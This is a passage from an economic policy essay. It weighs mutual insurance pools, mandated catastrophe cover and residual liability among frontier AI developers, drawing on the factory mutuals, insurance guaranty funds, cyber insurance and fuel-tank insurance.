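A fire that jumped from loom to loom led to a study of lubricating oil. At the temperature of a hot bearing, 24 percent of that mill's oil evaporated in ten hours, filling the room with flammable vapor. Atkinson collected oil samples and costs from nearly a hundred cotton mills. Among 55 mills making similar cloth, oil cost between 68 cents and $2.58 per thousand pounds of cloth. He sent all of them the table without names and told each mill only which entry was its own. He also told oil makers that he would warn members against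 their dangerous products. They threatened to sue, but a year later he could not find the volatile oil on the market. Several members saved more on lubricants over the next two years than they paid for insurance.

None of the associated mutuals had to charge its members extra between 1850 and 1900. The great fires in Chicago and Boston ruined many ordinary insurers in those years, and Atkinson believed that much of the mill owners' cover would have been worthless if they had relied on such insurers. The mutuals insured less than $200 million of property in 1878 and about $1 billion in 1900. The average premium in 1878 was still about 0.9 percent before refunds, close to the Boston company's original rate, so up to then members had benefited mainly from the refunds and the initial discount. Surplus sharing continues today. According to FM Global's *Annual Report 2021*, claims and expenses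 took about 83 percent of the company's premiums that year, and its board approved a credit for policyholders.

### Safer mills or a selection of safe mills

Allen's mutual turned dangerous mills away, so it would have had fewer fires than other insurers even if it had never prevented one. In an example from Atkinson, the mutuals dropped a large property with tall factory buildings and hazardous roofs. Its worst building burned down soon afterwards, and somebody else bore the loss. The mutuals also stayed out of crowded city districts, where a fire could spread from a careless neighbor's building however careful the owner was.

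The paper mills are better evidence of prevention. Their losses had been far above average, and the mutuals had to choose between dropping them and making them safer. The mutuals raised rates while owners rebuilt, and in 1887 they founded a separate mutual for paper mills so that the owners, as its directors, would learn to build properly. Over roughly the next decade, Atkinson's company had no paper mill loss above $5,000. Picker rooms followed a similar course. Owners protected them so heavily that their losses, relative to their value, eventually fell below those of the main mills.

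Selection can itself cause prevention, since an owner who wants the lower premium has to bring the mill up to the standard for admission. The mutuals probably both selected safer mills and made mills safer, but Atkinson's account doesn't show how much each contributed to their record. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with similar mills insured elsewhere. General improvements in factory building also reduced fires in these years, although the mutuals' own research led to some of them.

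If the 110 member mills shared losses equally, each would have borne less than 1 percent of the loss from its own fire through its share in the company. Lee and Ligon's theory implies that such small shares would motivate almost no safety effort. Something else must have kept the mills careful, most likely the inspections, the threat of losing cover, and the production an owner lost if a factory burned. Atkinson also reported that investor-owned insurers had recently adopted the same methods with excellent results. Ownership may therefore matter less as a financial incentive than as a reason for firms to trust an inspector and pay for research.

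Mill fires were also an easier problem. Most had simple physical causes, and there were enough of them to study. They rarely spread. In fifty years, only five seriously damaged a second building that the mutuals insured as a separate risk. The owner was usually the main victim. An AI pool would have about five members and few accidents to learn from, and the worst losses would fall on people outside it.

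### Trout's test

Trout offers a more general way to decide when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. This method compares how careful firms are with insurance to how careful they would be under lawsuits, market pressure and self-interest alone. The first step is to identify what already makes firms too careless, because if they already took the right amount of care, insurance could only make things worse. The next step is to check whether the insurer has the means and motive to correct the problem.

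Trout expects little benefit for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers. Customers leave a company whose product harms them, so the market already punishes carelessness. This pressure is weaker when a catastrophe mostly harms strangers, because they were never customers and the company may be unable to pay them. People and young organizations also tend to neglect events that are rare and very costly.

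*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists several things that distort developers' choices, including the race for market share and the prospect of being judgment-proof. Another is the underfunding of safety research, since such research costs one company money but also helps its competitors. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged the whole nuclear industry, and a comparable AI accident could do the same to the AI industry, so each developer has a reason to let the others pay for avoiding one. The last distortion is overconfidence. If developers disagree about how dangerous a model is, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to race ahead.

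For the second part of the test, Trout considers what kind of firm buys the insurance, what risk it covers, who sells it and how the market is organized. Trout's best candidate for frontier AI is a specialized monopoly insurer, ideally a mutual, that covers a few developers for catastrophic risks. Trout compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner who builds in brick also protects the neighbors but isn't paid for it. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from every house that doesn't catch fire, so it will pay for more prevention than any one homeowner would.

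This reasoning is sound for research and shared reputation but weaker for the race between developers. Trout argues that insurers help because they do not face the same competitive pressure as developers, but a mutual's owners would be the competing developers. Trout also argues that the mutual would be independent because no single member would control its board. That protects it from one reckless company but not from five companies that all want to release models quickly. However, if each company would slow down provided its rivals did too, the mutual would give them a way to agree to do so.

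### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout doubts that developers will set up such an insurer on their own, and considers two ways the law could require insurance. The first is a broad mandate covering many kinds of risk, with limits near $100 million and few restrictions on who could provide the insurance. Trout thinks this would do little good, because ordinary insurers could sell such policies without learning much about frontier models, and market pressure already addresses many of the smaller risks.

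The second mandate covers only catastrophes. Developers would need coverage limits of at least $2 billion from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and they could not use a pure captive. Commercial insurers are unlikely to offer that much cover for an AI catastrophe, and the rating requirement rules out thinly funded insurers. The ban on pure captives matters most for the richest companies. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captives, which are not independent enough to restrain their parent companies. The simplest way for developers to comply would then be to insure one another.

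If developers still failed to organize a mutual, Trout would have the government more or less force insurers to cover them through a joint-underwriting company, a pool for risks that nobody will otherwise insure. Developers would probably pay higher premiums and have a more hostile relationship with this company than with an insurer of their own. Trout intends that prospect to make the mutual attractive. In American nuclear insurance, a pool of insurers covers some risks and a mutual covers others.

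Higher limits also create more moral hazard, as Trout acknowledges. In the earlier example of a $60 billion accident, a $2 billion policy would have little effect, because a developer with $40 billion would still lose everything. But the same policy could pay for nearly all of a $2 billion accident. The mandate therefore weakens incentives most for accidents that are large by ordinary standards but that a rich developer could have paid for itself. Whether the insurer makes up for this depends on how well it inspects.

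Developers in the United States could form a mutual under existing law. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 lets businesses with similar liability risks jointly own an insurer, called a risk retention group, that is licensed in one state and can operate nationwide. The group can insure harm to outsiders but not damage to its members' own property, and it may not exclude a business solely to give its members a competitive advantage. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but does not allow boycotts. Trout infers that an AI mutual could not turn developers away arbitrarily, and suggests that the government encourage developers to form one by signaling that it would not challenge the mutual.

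### What the mutual would do

In the most recent version of the proposal, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) would give the mutual three jobs: enforcing safety standards, having members review one another's incidents, and pooling safety research. They think lawsuits cannot do this work because courts are slow and lack the expertise, and because most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

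The factory mutuals did versions of all three. They required sprinklers, tabulated the causes of fires and ran their own laboratory. Competitors could also learn from one another's records anonymously, as in Atkinson's table of oil costs, although staying anonymous is much harder among five developers than among 55 mills.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist all work for a company with an interest in the outcome. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance, standards and audits, and Trout is a research fellow there. They write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the company develops the risk models insurers need. A mutual would need such models too, and might buy them. Trout finished the research for the 2025 paper before joining the company and without its funding. The argument does not depend on who makes it, but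 the company's interest is a reason to be wary of its optimism about how well an insurer can assess a frontier model.

### How much pooled research could offset

Pooled research is the easiest of the three jobs to defend. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would cut each of five developers' expected losses by $40 million. No developer would pay for it alone, although it would cut their combined expected losses by $200 million. A mutual that insured those losses would have good reason to fund the project, and the work could start before the members had agreed on how to inspect or punish one another.

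The members might respond to safer technology by spending less on safety themselves, however. If research multiplies the chance of an accident in the earlier example by r at every level of safety spending x, the chance becomes

p(x) = r × 5% × exp(−x/0.5).

Under the equal split, each developer has $12 billion at stake and stops spending once its chance of an accident falls to 4.2 percent. If research removes a tenth of the danger (r = 0.9), the developer spends $0.04 billion instead of $0.09 billion to reach the same 4.2 percent. Accidents become rarer only after research has removed about a sixth of the danger and developers have stopped spending altogether. Research would have to remove three-quarters of the danger to match the 1.25 percent chance that each developer had without a pool.

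Research that makes safety spending more effective works better, because it gives developers a reason to keep spending. If $250 million did what $500 million did before, the chance of an accident under the equal split would halve to 2.1 percent. To get back to 1.25 percent, each dollar would have to be a little over three times as effective. Cheaper and more reliable ways to test a model might do this, though a threefold improvement would be hard to achieve. Judging from these figures, which come from an invented example, research alone is unlikely to make up for a badly designed pool, so the mutual would also have to inspect its members.

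Shared research does not require a mutual. Insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 to study car crashes, and they paid for Underwriters' Laboratories to test electrical products. Both served customers of many insurers. Frontier developers could fund a joint laboratory and still bear their own losses, which would avoid the moral hazard. But a mutual collects premiums every year and loses money when the research fails, so its members are less likely to neglect the laboratory.

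### The problem with negligence law

A liability insurer saves money when its customers cause less harm, but also when victims cannot prove their cases. Trout reports that after computer breaches, some insurers have provided lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the customer less likely to lose in court, but it also learned less about preventing the next breach.

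This temptation could be greater for a mutual that insures the whole industry. Suppose its researchers could develop a safeguard that would cost each developer $100 million a year and prevent $300 million of expected harm to outsiders. If developers must pay for all the harm they cause, the mutual gains from the work. Under negligence law, developers that already meet the accepted standard of care owe nothing for that harm, so preventing it saves the mutual no money. Once the safeguard exists, courts may come to expect it and members without it could be liable, so the mutual may prefer not to look for it. American courts can find a whole industry negligent, as a federal appeals court did in 1932 with tugboat owners who had not fitted radios. But a victim would have to show that a better precaution was available, and many of the people who knew about it would work for the mutual.

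The factory mutuals did not have this problem, because they insured the mills themselves. They had to pay when a mill burned whether or not anyone had been negligent, so every fire they prevented saved them a claim. A pool that covers AI developers' liability to strangers would have the same incentive only if the law made the developers pay regardless of fault.

Trout recommends strict liability for catastrophic harms, under which the insurer would gain little by hiding evidence of negligence. Trout also supports rules that require companies to disclose their safeguards, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The precedent is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries without proof of fault, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.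 The decline that Trout cites fits the argument only loosely, since it began more than a decade after the first of these laws, and factories changed in many other ways over those years.

Developers that cannot pay for all the harm they cause take less care under strict liability than under negligence law, as in Shavell's analysis of judgment-proof firms. In the example without a pool, switching from a well-set negligence standard to strict liability would raise each developer's chance of an accident from 0.83 percent to 1.25 percent. A mutual that measured its members' care and set their premiums accordingly would undo the increase.

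## The case for making rivals pay only after the responsible developer cannot

A pool weakens safety effort because the other members start paying while the developer at fault can still pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes a law under which the developer that caused a catastrophe would pay damages until its money ran out, and only then would all the other frontier developers together have to pay the rest.

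Unlike a mutual, this scheme would require every developer to take part and would collect no premiums in advance. It would not protect the developer at fault, because rivals would pay victims only after that developer had nothing left. Companies would be unlikely to set this up voluntarily. Friedman models the scheme on state guaranty funds, which pay the customers of failed insurance companies and charge the surviving insurers. American states have had such funds for about fifty years, so there is some evidence on how companies behave under them.

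Friedman wants to correct three problems: developers could not pay for the largest losses they might cause, they are racing one another, and regulators write rules more slowly than the technology changes. Because developers know more than regulators, Friedman would let developers decide how to make one another safer. They might agree on outside audits or share alignment tools, which detect and limit dangerous behavior by an AI system. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive an antitrust challenge but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

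Friedman acknowledges that the law would have little effect if courts rarely held the first developer liable. This is a real weakness while courts have so few precedents on AI agents.

### The exhaustion threshold

Under Friedman's simplest trigger, an exhaustion threshold, rivals owe nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. In the earlier example of a $60 billion accident, the developer at fault pays its full $40 billion and the other four pay $5 billion each. The developer at fault loses as much as it would without a pool, so its chance of causing the accident stays at 1.25 percent, but victims receive $60 billion instead of $40 billion.

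The threshold therefore avoids the harm that an equal split would do, but any improvement in safety has to come from the rivals. Each rival now expects to pay $250 million a year for the others' accidents, because each of its four competitors has a 1.25 percent chance per year of costing it $5 billion.

Suppose the rivals could get developer A to raise its safety spending to the efficient $0.90 billion. A's chance of an accident would fall to 0.83 percent, saving the four rivals a combined $83 million or so a year. A would be only about $36 million worse off, since the extra spending also reduces its own expected loss. The rivals could compensate A and everyone would gain. But each rival saves only $21 million, which is less than A would need, so no rival would pay A alone, and each would prefer that the others paid.

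Friedman makes a similar argument about alignment tools, which are easy to copy and therefore hard to profit from. In the example, a developer that gave away a tool cutting each rival's chance of an accident from 1.25 percent to 1 percent would save $50 million a year, provided the rivals did not respond by spending less on safety. Without residual liability, the developer would save nothing on damages by making its rivals safer.

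Friedman also expects developers to form mutuals to cover their new liability. These could offer basic cover to members that meet a minimum standard and more cover to those that exceed it. But a mutual of the same five companies could not spread the extra $20 billion any further, because the four rivals already split it equally. It could still collect the money in advance and inspect its members. If it also paid the first $40 billion that a responsible member owes, the moral hazard would return.

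Trout lists Friedman's proposal among several market-based ways to govern AI and complains that the alternatives to insurance "seem to be trying to reinvent the wheel". The insurance industry already has experienced companies and established regulation. The criticism is a little unfair to Friedman, whose law could give developers a reason to buy insurance or set up an insurer.

### Paying before the developer fails

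Friedman is not sure that a developer should always have to go bankrupt before its rivals pay. The developer might be close to a major advance in safety, or be the company best able to limit further harm. If it went bankrupt, its staff and technology could also end up with less scrupulous companies, including foreign competitors. The law could therefore make rivals start paying once losses pass a fixed sum, or a percentage of what the responsible developer can afford. It could also let a public authority decide when rivals pay, or generally require the developer to run out of money first but allow exceptions.

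Making rivals pay sooner brings back moral hazard. If rivals in the example began to pay once damages passed $20 billion, the developer at fault would have half as much at stake, and its chance of an accident would double to 2.5 percent. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer would repay over time. A developer that triggered residual liability could also lose access to government grants and to regulatory safe harbors, which shield companies that follow certain rules from penalties or lawsuits.

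Loans could make the responsible developer pay at least as much as it would under the exhaustion threshold. With a $20 billion trigger, the rivals would lend $40 billion. If the developer repaid half, it would pay $40 billion in all, the same as under the exhaustion threshold. If it repaid everything, it would bear the full $60 billion, more than its rivals and victims could have recovered through bankruptcy. Full repayment is possible if a company that keeps its staff and customers earns more than a liquidator could get for its assets. However, a developer deep in debt to its competitors has little of its own money to lose in a second accident and needs revenue urgently, so it may be tempted to release its next model too early.

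Exceptions for valuable developers are riskier. Any developer can claim to be close to a breakthrough, and outsiders will find that hard to check. If a developer expected a 50 percent chance of rescue by the authority at $20 billion, its expected stake would be $30 billion and its chance of an accident would be 1.7 percent. The companies with the largest safety teams would probably have the best claim to a rescue, so the exception could weaken the safety incentives of some of the developers whose care matters most.

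Friedman also replies that the remaining moral hazard could be useful. Judgment-proof developers already take risks at the public's expense. Residual liability would shift some of that cost to their competitors, who would press a rival harder the more reckless they expected it to become.

In the example, lowering the trigger from $40 billion to $20 billion does give the four rivals four times as much reason to watch the developer, because their expected cost from its accidents rises from $250 million a year to $1 billion. But the accident also becomes twice as likely, so their pressure would have to halve the risk just to make the public as safe as under the exhaustion threshold. That pressure might not work, so it does not justify accepting a known increase in risk.

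### Shares that follow size

Friedman would divide the unpaid damages according to each developer's risk, estimated by a formula from inputs such as computing power, parameter count (the number of adjustable values in a model) and revenue from AI products. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman's shorter account of the proposal, mentions only computing power and revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also uses formulas to set what banks pay. Friedman expects the arrangement to encourage care, because a safer developer would owe less when a rival caused a catastrophe.

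If the formula could measure each developer's actual chance of causing an accident, this effect would be strong. Let q be a developer's own chance and p the chance for each of its four rivals. Its expected yearly payment for their accidents, in billions of dollars, is

4p × 20 × q/(q + 3p).

The fraction at the end is the developer's share of the $20 billion that the four paying companies owe. When all five are equally safe, a small cut in q reduces this payment by as much as if the developer had another $15 billion at stake in its own accidents. The developer would therefore act as if an accident could cost it $55 billion. It would spend $0.85 billion a year on safety and have a 0.91 percent chance of an accident, close to the 0.83 percent under the best arrangement.

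Computing power and revenue mostly measure size, which is related to risk because a bigger developer probably has more capable models and more users. But two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one tested its models for months and the other for a weekend, so neither could reduce its share by testing more. If the formula counted all computing power, a developer would even owe more for the computing power it used on safety tests. A formula based only on size would remove the $15 billion of extra incentive, and each developer would again have $40 billion at stake.

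Parameter count has another problem, which Friedman raises in discussing slow regulation. A rule that applied only above a fixed number of parameters could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs may do more with fewer parameters. An allocation formula based on parameter count would understate the risk of those same models.

### Risk-taking under the insurance guaranty funds

The funds that Friedman copies also pay only when the responsible company cannot, and they also set each member's share by its size. Bohn and Hall (1999), in *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers*, explain that insurers must belong to a state's fund to get a license there. The fund acts only after an insurer becomes insolvent. It then pays policyholders' claims, usually up to a limit of $300,000 to $500,000 per claim, and charges the surviving insurers in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state.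 The charges do not depend on how likely an insurer is to fail.

Liquidators handed over an average of only 37 cents for each dollar of assets that an insurer had before becoming insolvent. If victims recovered the same fraction of a developer's $40 billion, the four rivals in the example would each owe about $11 billion instead of $5 billion. The developer's owners would still lose everything, so its own incentive would not change.

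States passed their guaranty laws at different times, which helps researchers separate the laws' effect from nationwide changes. *Guaranty funds and risk-taking* (Lee, Mayers and Smith, 1997) studied the investments of property and liability insurers around laws passed between 1969 and 1981. Investments became riskier after the laws, but the increase was statistically significant only for investor-owned insurers. A likely reason is that their shareholders keep the profit if a risky investment succeeds, while other insurers help pay the claims if it fails. A mutual has no separate shareholders to collect that profit. Frontier developers have outside investors, so the result for investor-owned insurers is more relevant to them.

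Lee and Smith, in *Property-Casualty Insurance Guaranty Funds and Insurer Vulnerability to Misfortune*, also present evidence that after guaranty fund laws passed, insurers' managers shifted risk by reducing the reserves they held for claims. The evidence was strongest for commercial multi-peril insurance, which covers businesses against several kinds of loss. An AI developer could similarly shift risk by paying cash out to its shareholders or parent company. If a developer in the example moved $20 billion out of the courts' reach, its own stake would halve and its rivals would owe another $20 billion. Friedman's law would probably need a minimum asset requirement to prevent this.

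Risk increased even though an insurer had to fail before anyone else paid. Bohn and Hall's explanation is that customers had less reason to avoid a weak insurer once a fund guaranteed their claims. An insurer close to failure could then in effect borrow cash from its customers by selling more policies, even at prices too low to cover the eventual claims.

To look for this behavior, Bohn and Hall compared 135 insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995 with 540 solvent insurers of similar size. Over 35 percent of the failed companies had increased their total premiums by more than half, after inflation, in the two years before failure. Among the solvent companies, fewer than half as many had grown that fast. The failed companies that grew this fast also moved into insurance where claims take years to arrive, which rose from an average of 31 percent of their premiums to 70 percent.

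Rapid growth at low prices can ruin an insurer with or without a guaranty fund, and Bohn and Hall say that their comparison does not formally test cause. However, the growth followed the pattern one would expect if the guarantee mattered. It was mainly in liability insurance for individuals, where claims usually fall within the funds' limits. Growth in corporate liability insurance, where claims more often exceed the limits, was smaller and not statistically significant.

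Later research suggests a more limited effect. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, found that guaranty funds did little overall to make customers less sensitive to an insurer's risk. But when insurers were downgraded from A−, a rating that many buyers treat as a minimum, business without a guarantee grew more slowly than guaranteed business, by as much as 14.9 percent for commercial insurers. Grace, Kamiya and colleagues, in *Market Discipline and Guaranty Funds in Life Insurance*, also found that after 16 states introduced funds, market discipline weakened somewhat, mostly for insurers with low ratings.

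This problem with customers should be smaller for AI. A developer does not raise money from the people it might harm, and most victims of a catastrophe would be strangers who had never looked at its finances. Some business customers might stop checking whether a developer could cover their losses as promised, but only if the law guaranteed those claims too.

The behavior of companies close to failure is more relevant. In the example, a developer with only $10 billion left spends nothing on safety and has a 5 percent chance of causing the accident. If the accident happened, its four rivals would owe $12.5 billion each. Each rival's expected payment for this developer is ten times that for a healthy one. The developer would be just as careless without residual liability, but making rivals pay only after its own money runs out gives it no new reason to be careful, so its rivals would have to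 find a way to stop it.

### A reason to watch without a power to intervene

Guaranty funds give insurers a financial reason to restrain weak competitors, but state insurance departments hold the power to do so. Bohn and Hall found that more public supervision was associated with somewhat less reckless growth. Among failed insurers, a 10 percent increase in a state's examiners per company was associated with a 2 percent fall in the probability of rapid growth. This is only a correlation, and it may understate any benefit of supervision, because states may hire more examiners when their insurers are already in trouble.

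The surviving insurers could also limit their losses by doing less business in the affected state. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025), in *Insurance Guaranty Funds*, studied 48 failures of homeowners' insurers between 2000 and 2016. They compared how the same solvent insurer behaved in states where the failed company had operated and in states where it had not. Once a competitor was in distress but not yet insolvent, solvent insurers' premiums in the exposed states fell by 6.5 percent relative to the other states. After the insolvency, the gap was 10.5 percent. The yearly chance that an insurer left an exposed state also rose, by 0.8 percentage points during the distress and 1.3 after the insolvency.

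The rules rewarded this retreat. An insurer's share of the bill depended on its premiums in the one or two years before the insolvency, so shrinking early reduced what it owed. Annual payments were capped at about 1 to 2 percent of current premiums, so shrinking later postponed them. Abramson and colleagues found declines even after failures caused by bad management or accounting errors, which suggests that insurers were not simply reacting to a hurricane that had changed their view of the risk. The fall in premiums was more than twice as large in states that did not let insurers deduct part of the charge from their taxes.

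Friedman's formula could produce a similar response. A developer that saw a competitor in trouble could report less of its revenue as AI revenue, or move work to a country or an affiliate outside the law's reach. The public might benefit if developers cut back their AI work and built fewer dangerous models, but moving the same work elsewhere would leave fewer companies to pay for the same risk. However, an AI catastrophe might come without the warning that usually precedes an insurer's failure, leaving developers no time to reduce their shares of the cost.

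New York's fund collects money before insurers fail, and Abramson and colleagues found no significant retreat there. The comparison involves only one state, but it suggests that developers should pay into a fund in advance. Residual liability would then look more like a pool, because developers would contribute regularly, but the fund would pay nothing for the responsible developer until that developer's own money had run out.

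Friedman's law would give developers less power over one another than a mutual has over its members. The mutual that Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose would enforce safety standards, and a mutual can refuse to renew a member's policy. Under Friedman's law, developers would have to negotiate any right to inspect one another. A company that refused would remain in the scheme, and its rivals would still have to pay any damages it could not.

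## Whether a pool can charge each developer for its own risk

Under residual liability, rivals would have to negotiate with a reckless developer, whereas a mutual could charge it more. In the example of the $60 billion accident, pooling made developers more careful only if the pool knew how much care each one took. A mutual's effect on safety therefore depends largely on whether an insurer can tell how dangerous a particular developer is.

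The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers can often do this in any industry. Trout is more hopeful, but cites them for cases in which insurers failed to curb moral hazard, underpriced risks to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. Sceptics think insurers' tools against moral hazard mostly limit carelessness that insurance itself causes. Even with those tools, a customer may be more careless than he would be with no insurance, though less careless than full cover alone would make him.

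### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, apply the argument to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They describe an October 2012 meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held with experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer breaches and attacks. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but most insurers never tied their prices to security.

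One reason was that insurers lacked data. American companies had to report breaches of personal information but could keep most other attacks quiet, and usually did. Attackers also changed their methods, so one year's claims did not reliably predict the next year's. Insurers did not foresee a surge of ransomware (attacks that lock up a company's data until it pays) in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

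Insurers also struggled to judge individual companies. They relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Closer inspection cost money, and brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep it light. Most insurers ended up pricing by revenue and industry. Improving security didn't lower a company's premium, so companies had little financial reason to do it.

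Schwarcz and Wolff expect most kinds of AI risk to be harder still, because AI systems are more complex, few incidents become public, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. They make an exception for harms like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and could become frequent enough to study. For the rest they recommend regulation, starting with compulsory incident reports, though they admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the original case for insurers as regulators in 2012. They thought government was worse placed in one respect because nobody pays regulators for performance, according to the Cato Institute's condensed version of their article.

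A mutual of frontier developers would avoid some of the cyber insurers' problems. A cyber insurer that demands a thorough inspection can lose the customer to a rival that only sends a questionnaire, but a mutual might be the only seller of catastrophe cover. With five members, it could also afford to keep specialists at each company for months. But it would have even less data than cyber insurers, which receive many claims.

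### How accurate the premium has to be

A premium need not be perfect to do some good. Suppose that in the example the premium picks up a fraction λ of any change in a member's true risk. If λ is 0.4 and a developer takes precautions that cut the pool's expected claims by $100 million, its premium falls by $40 million. The other $60 million stays in the pool as surplus, and the developer gets a fifth of it, or $12 million, so it gains $52 million in all. With a retention of R billion dollars, the developer acts as if its stake, in billions, were

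R + (60 − R) × (λ + (1 − λ)/5).

A developer with $40 billion takes as much care as it would without a pool when this comes to 40.

| Retention | Share of a change in risk that the premium must pick up for the pool to do no harm |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| $10bn | 50% |
| $20bn | 38% |
| $30bn | 17% |
| $35bn | 0% |

Without a retention, then, the pool reduces care unless its premiums reflect well over half of any change a developer makes to its own risk. The threshold is lower for poorer developers. If a developer has only $12 billion to lose, any λ above zero increases care.

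The fraction λ measures only how the premium responds to care, so a premium based on revenue may separate large risks from small ones quite well and still have a λ of zero.

### Conditions, crude charges and scenarios

A pool can partly avoid the pricing problem by refusing to cover any developer that lacks a particular safeguard. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that an insurer with its own money at risk would keep monitoring a developer and could make continued cover depend on fixing problems. These conditions would directly affect how careful a developer was, and the insurer would not have to know exactly how much each safeguard reduced the risk. It would still have to know which safeguards worked, which cyber insurers often did not. A developer would also have no reason to do more than the policy required.

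Charging by size deals with a different problem. Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much they do it. In Trout's example of driving, care is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and activity is the number of miles. Trout considers care harder for insurers to assess and influence.

Suppose the pool charged each developer $750 million a year, which is the expected damage at the level of care developers take without a pool, and varied the charge only with computing power. A developer that wanted 10 percent more computing power would pay another $75 million, so it would expand only if the expansion was worth at least that much. If it instead spent another $200 million on safety, enough to reach the efficient level, the pool's expected claims would fall by $250 million, but its own premium would not change. It would get back only $50 million through the surplus,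 so it would not spend the $200 million. A charge based only on computing power can therefore limit the amount of risky work, but it gives developers very little reason to take more care.

To make up for missing loss data, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a program for AI similar to the terrorism insurance program that Congress set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under that program, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack each year and has insurers estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane full of fuel over data centers in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the exact location and how quickly service returns, and insurers work out the property damage, economic losses and disability claims. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. One scenario,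 an attack on nuclear power plants, had estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

*Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), explains why scenarios are needed. Analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has imagined, and they tend to infer future risks only from past ones. But the Treasury's scenarios assume the attack happens, so they help an insurer estimate how large a loss might be, but not how likely it is or which developer is more likely to cause it. That may be enough to decide how much money a pool needs, or to set a charge by scale. To influence how careful developers are, the pool would need its underwriters to estimate how much a given safeguard lowers the chance of the scenario, which is the estimate they are least equipped to make.

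### Flat and risk-based charges for fuel tanks

The best direct comparison of flat and risk-based charges comes from insurance for underground fuel tanks at American gas stations. Old steel tanks corrode, and the leaking fuel can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the federal government required owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, partly because a serious cleanup could cost more than a small station was worth. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, argue that insurance is more effective than fines against this "judgment-proof problem", because small firms can escape fines through bankruptcy.

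Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide the cover. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whatever its age or condition, and a fuel tax paid for the rest. The funds nominally required owners to meet technical standards. But *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) cites a federal official who said that states did not always withhold money from owners who broke the rules, because the money was meant for cleaning up sites. An AI pool that threatened to reject a careless developer's claim would face the same problem, because rejecting it could leave victims unpaid.

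By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. One large insurer charged basic rates from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old. Another generally declined to cover bare steel tanks from 1975 that had no protection against corrosion. At such rates, a station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in one year by replacing them. A double-walled replacement cost up to $3,000 more than a single-walled one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years.

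Yin and colleagues compared the change in Michigan with that in the two neighboring states, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Nearly every owner in a state was in the same scheme, so the results cannot come from risky owners choosing one kind of insurance and safe owners the other. Leaks became rarer in all three states as owners replaced old tanks to meet federal standards.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
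|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 60.6% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46.2% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49.0% |

Michigan's rate fell more than Illinois's did, by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites, or 23 percent of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years that meant about 3,200 fewer leaks and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs. About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open throughout, which suggests that their owners took more care. The other half came from stations that closed. Michigan did not lose more stations than Illinois overall, but the ones it lost had leaked more, and they shut sooner. Risk-based premiums therefore seem to have increased care and reduced activity where it was most dangerous.

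Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. Some of its gain may also have come from timing, since many old stations in Illinois stayed open until a federal deadline at the end of 1998 and then closed together. Private insurers could also refuse to cover bad tanks, so price was not the only thing that changed. Owners with private insurance had some reason to hide leaks, but the penalty for not reporting one was $11,000 a day, and regulators required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank. Even with these doubts, an effect this large is good evidence that risk-based insurance can reduce accidents.

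An earlier leak raised the premium by only 10 to 20 percent, while a tank's age and construction could change it tenfold. Insurers could price a tank that had never leaked because engineers knew what made tanks leak. In one study of several hundred sites in California, over 75 percent of leaks came from tanks or pipes more than 15 years old. Nobody has comparable knowledge about which AI models will cause a catastrophe.

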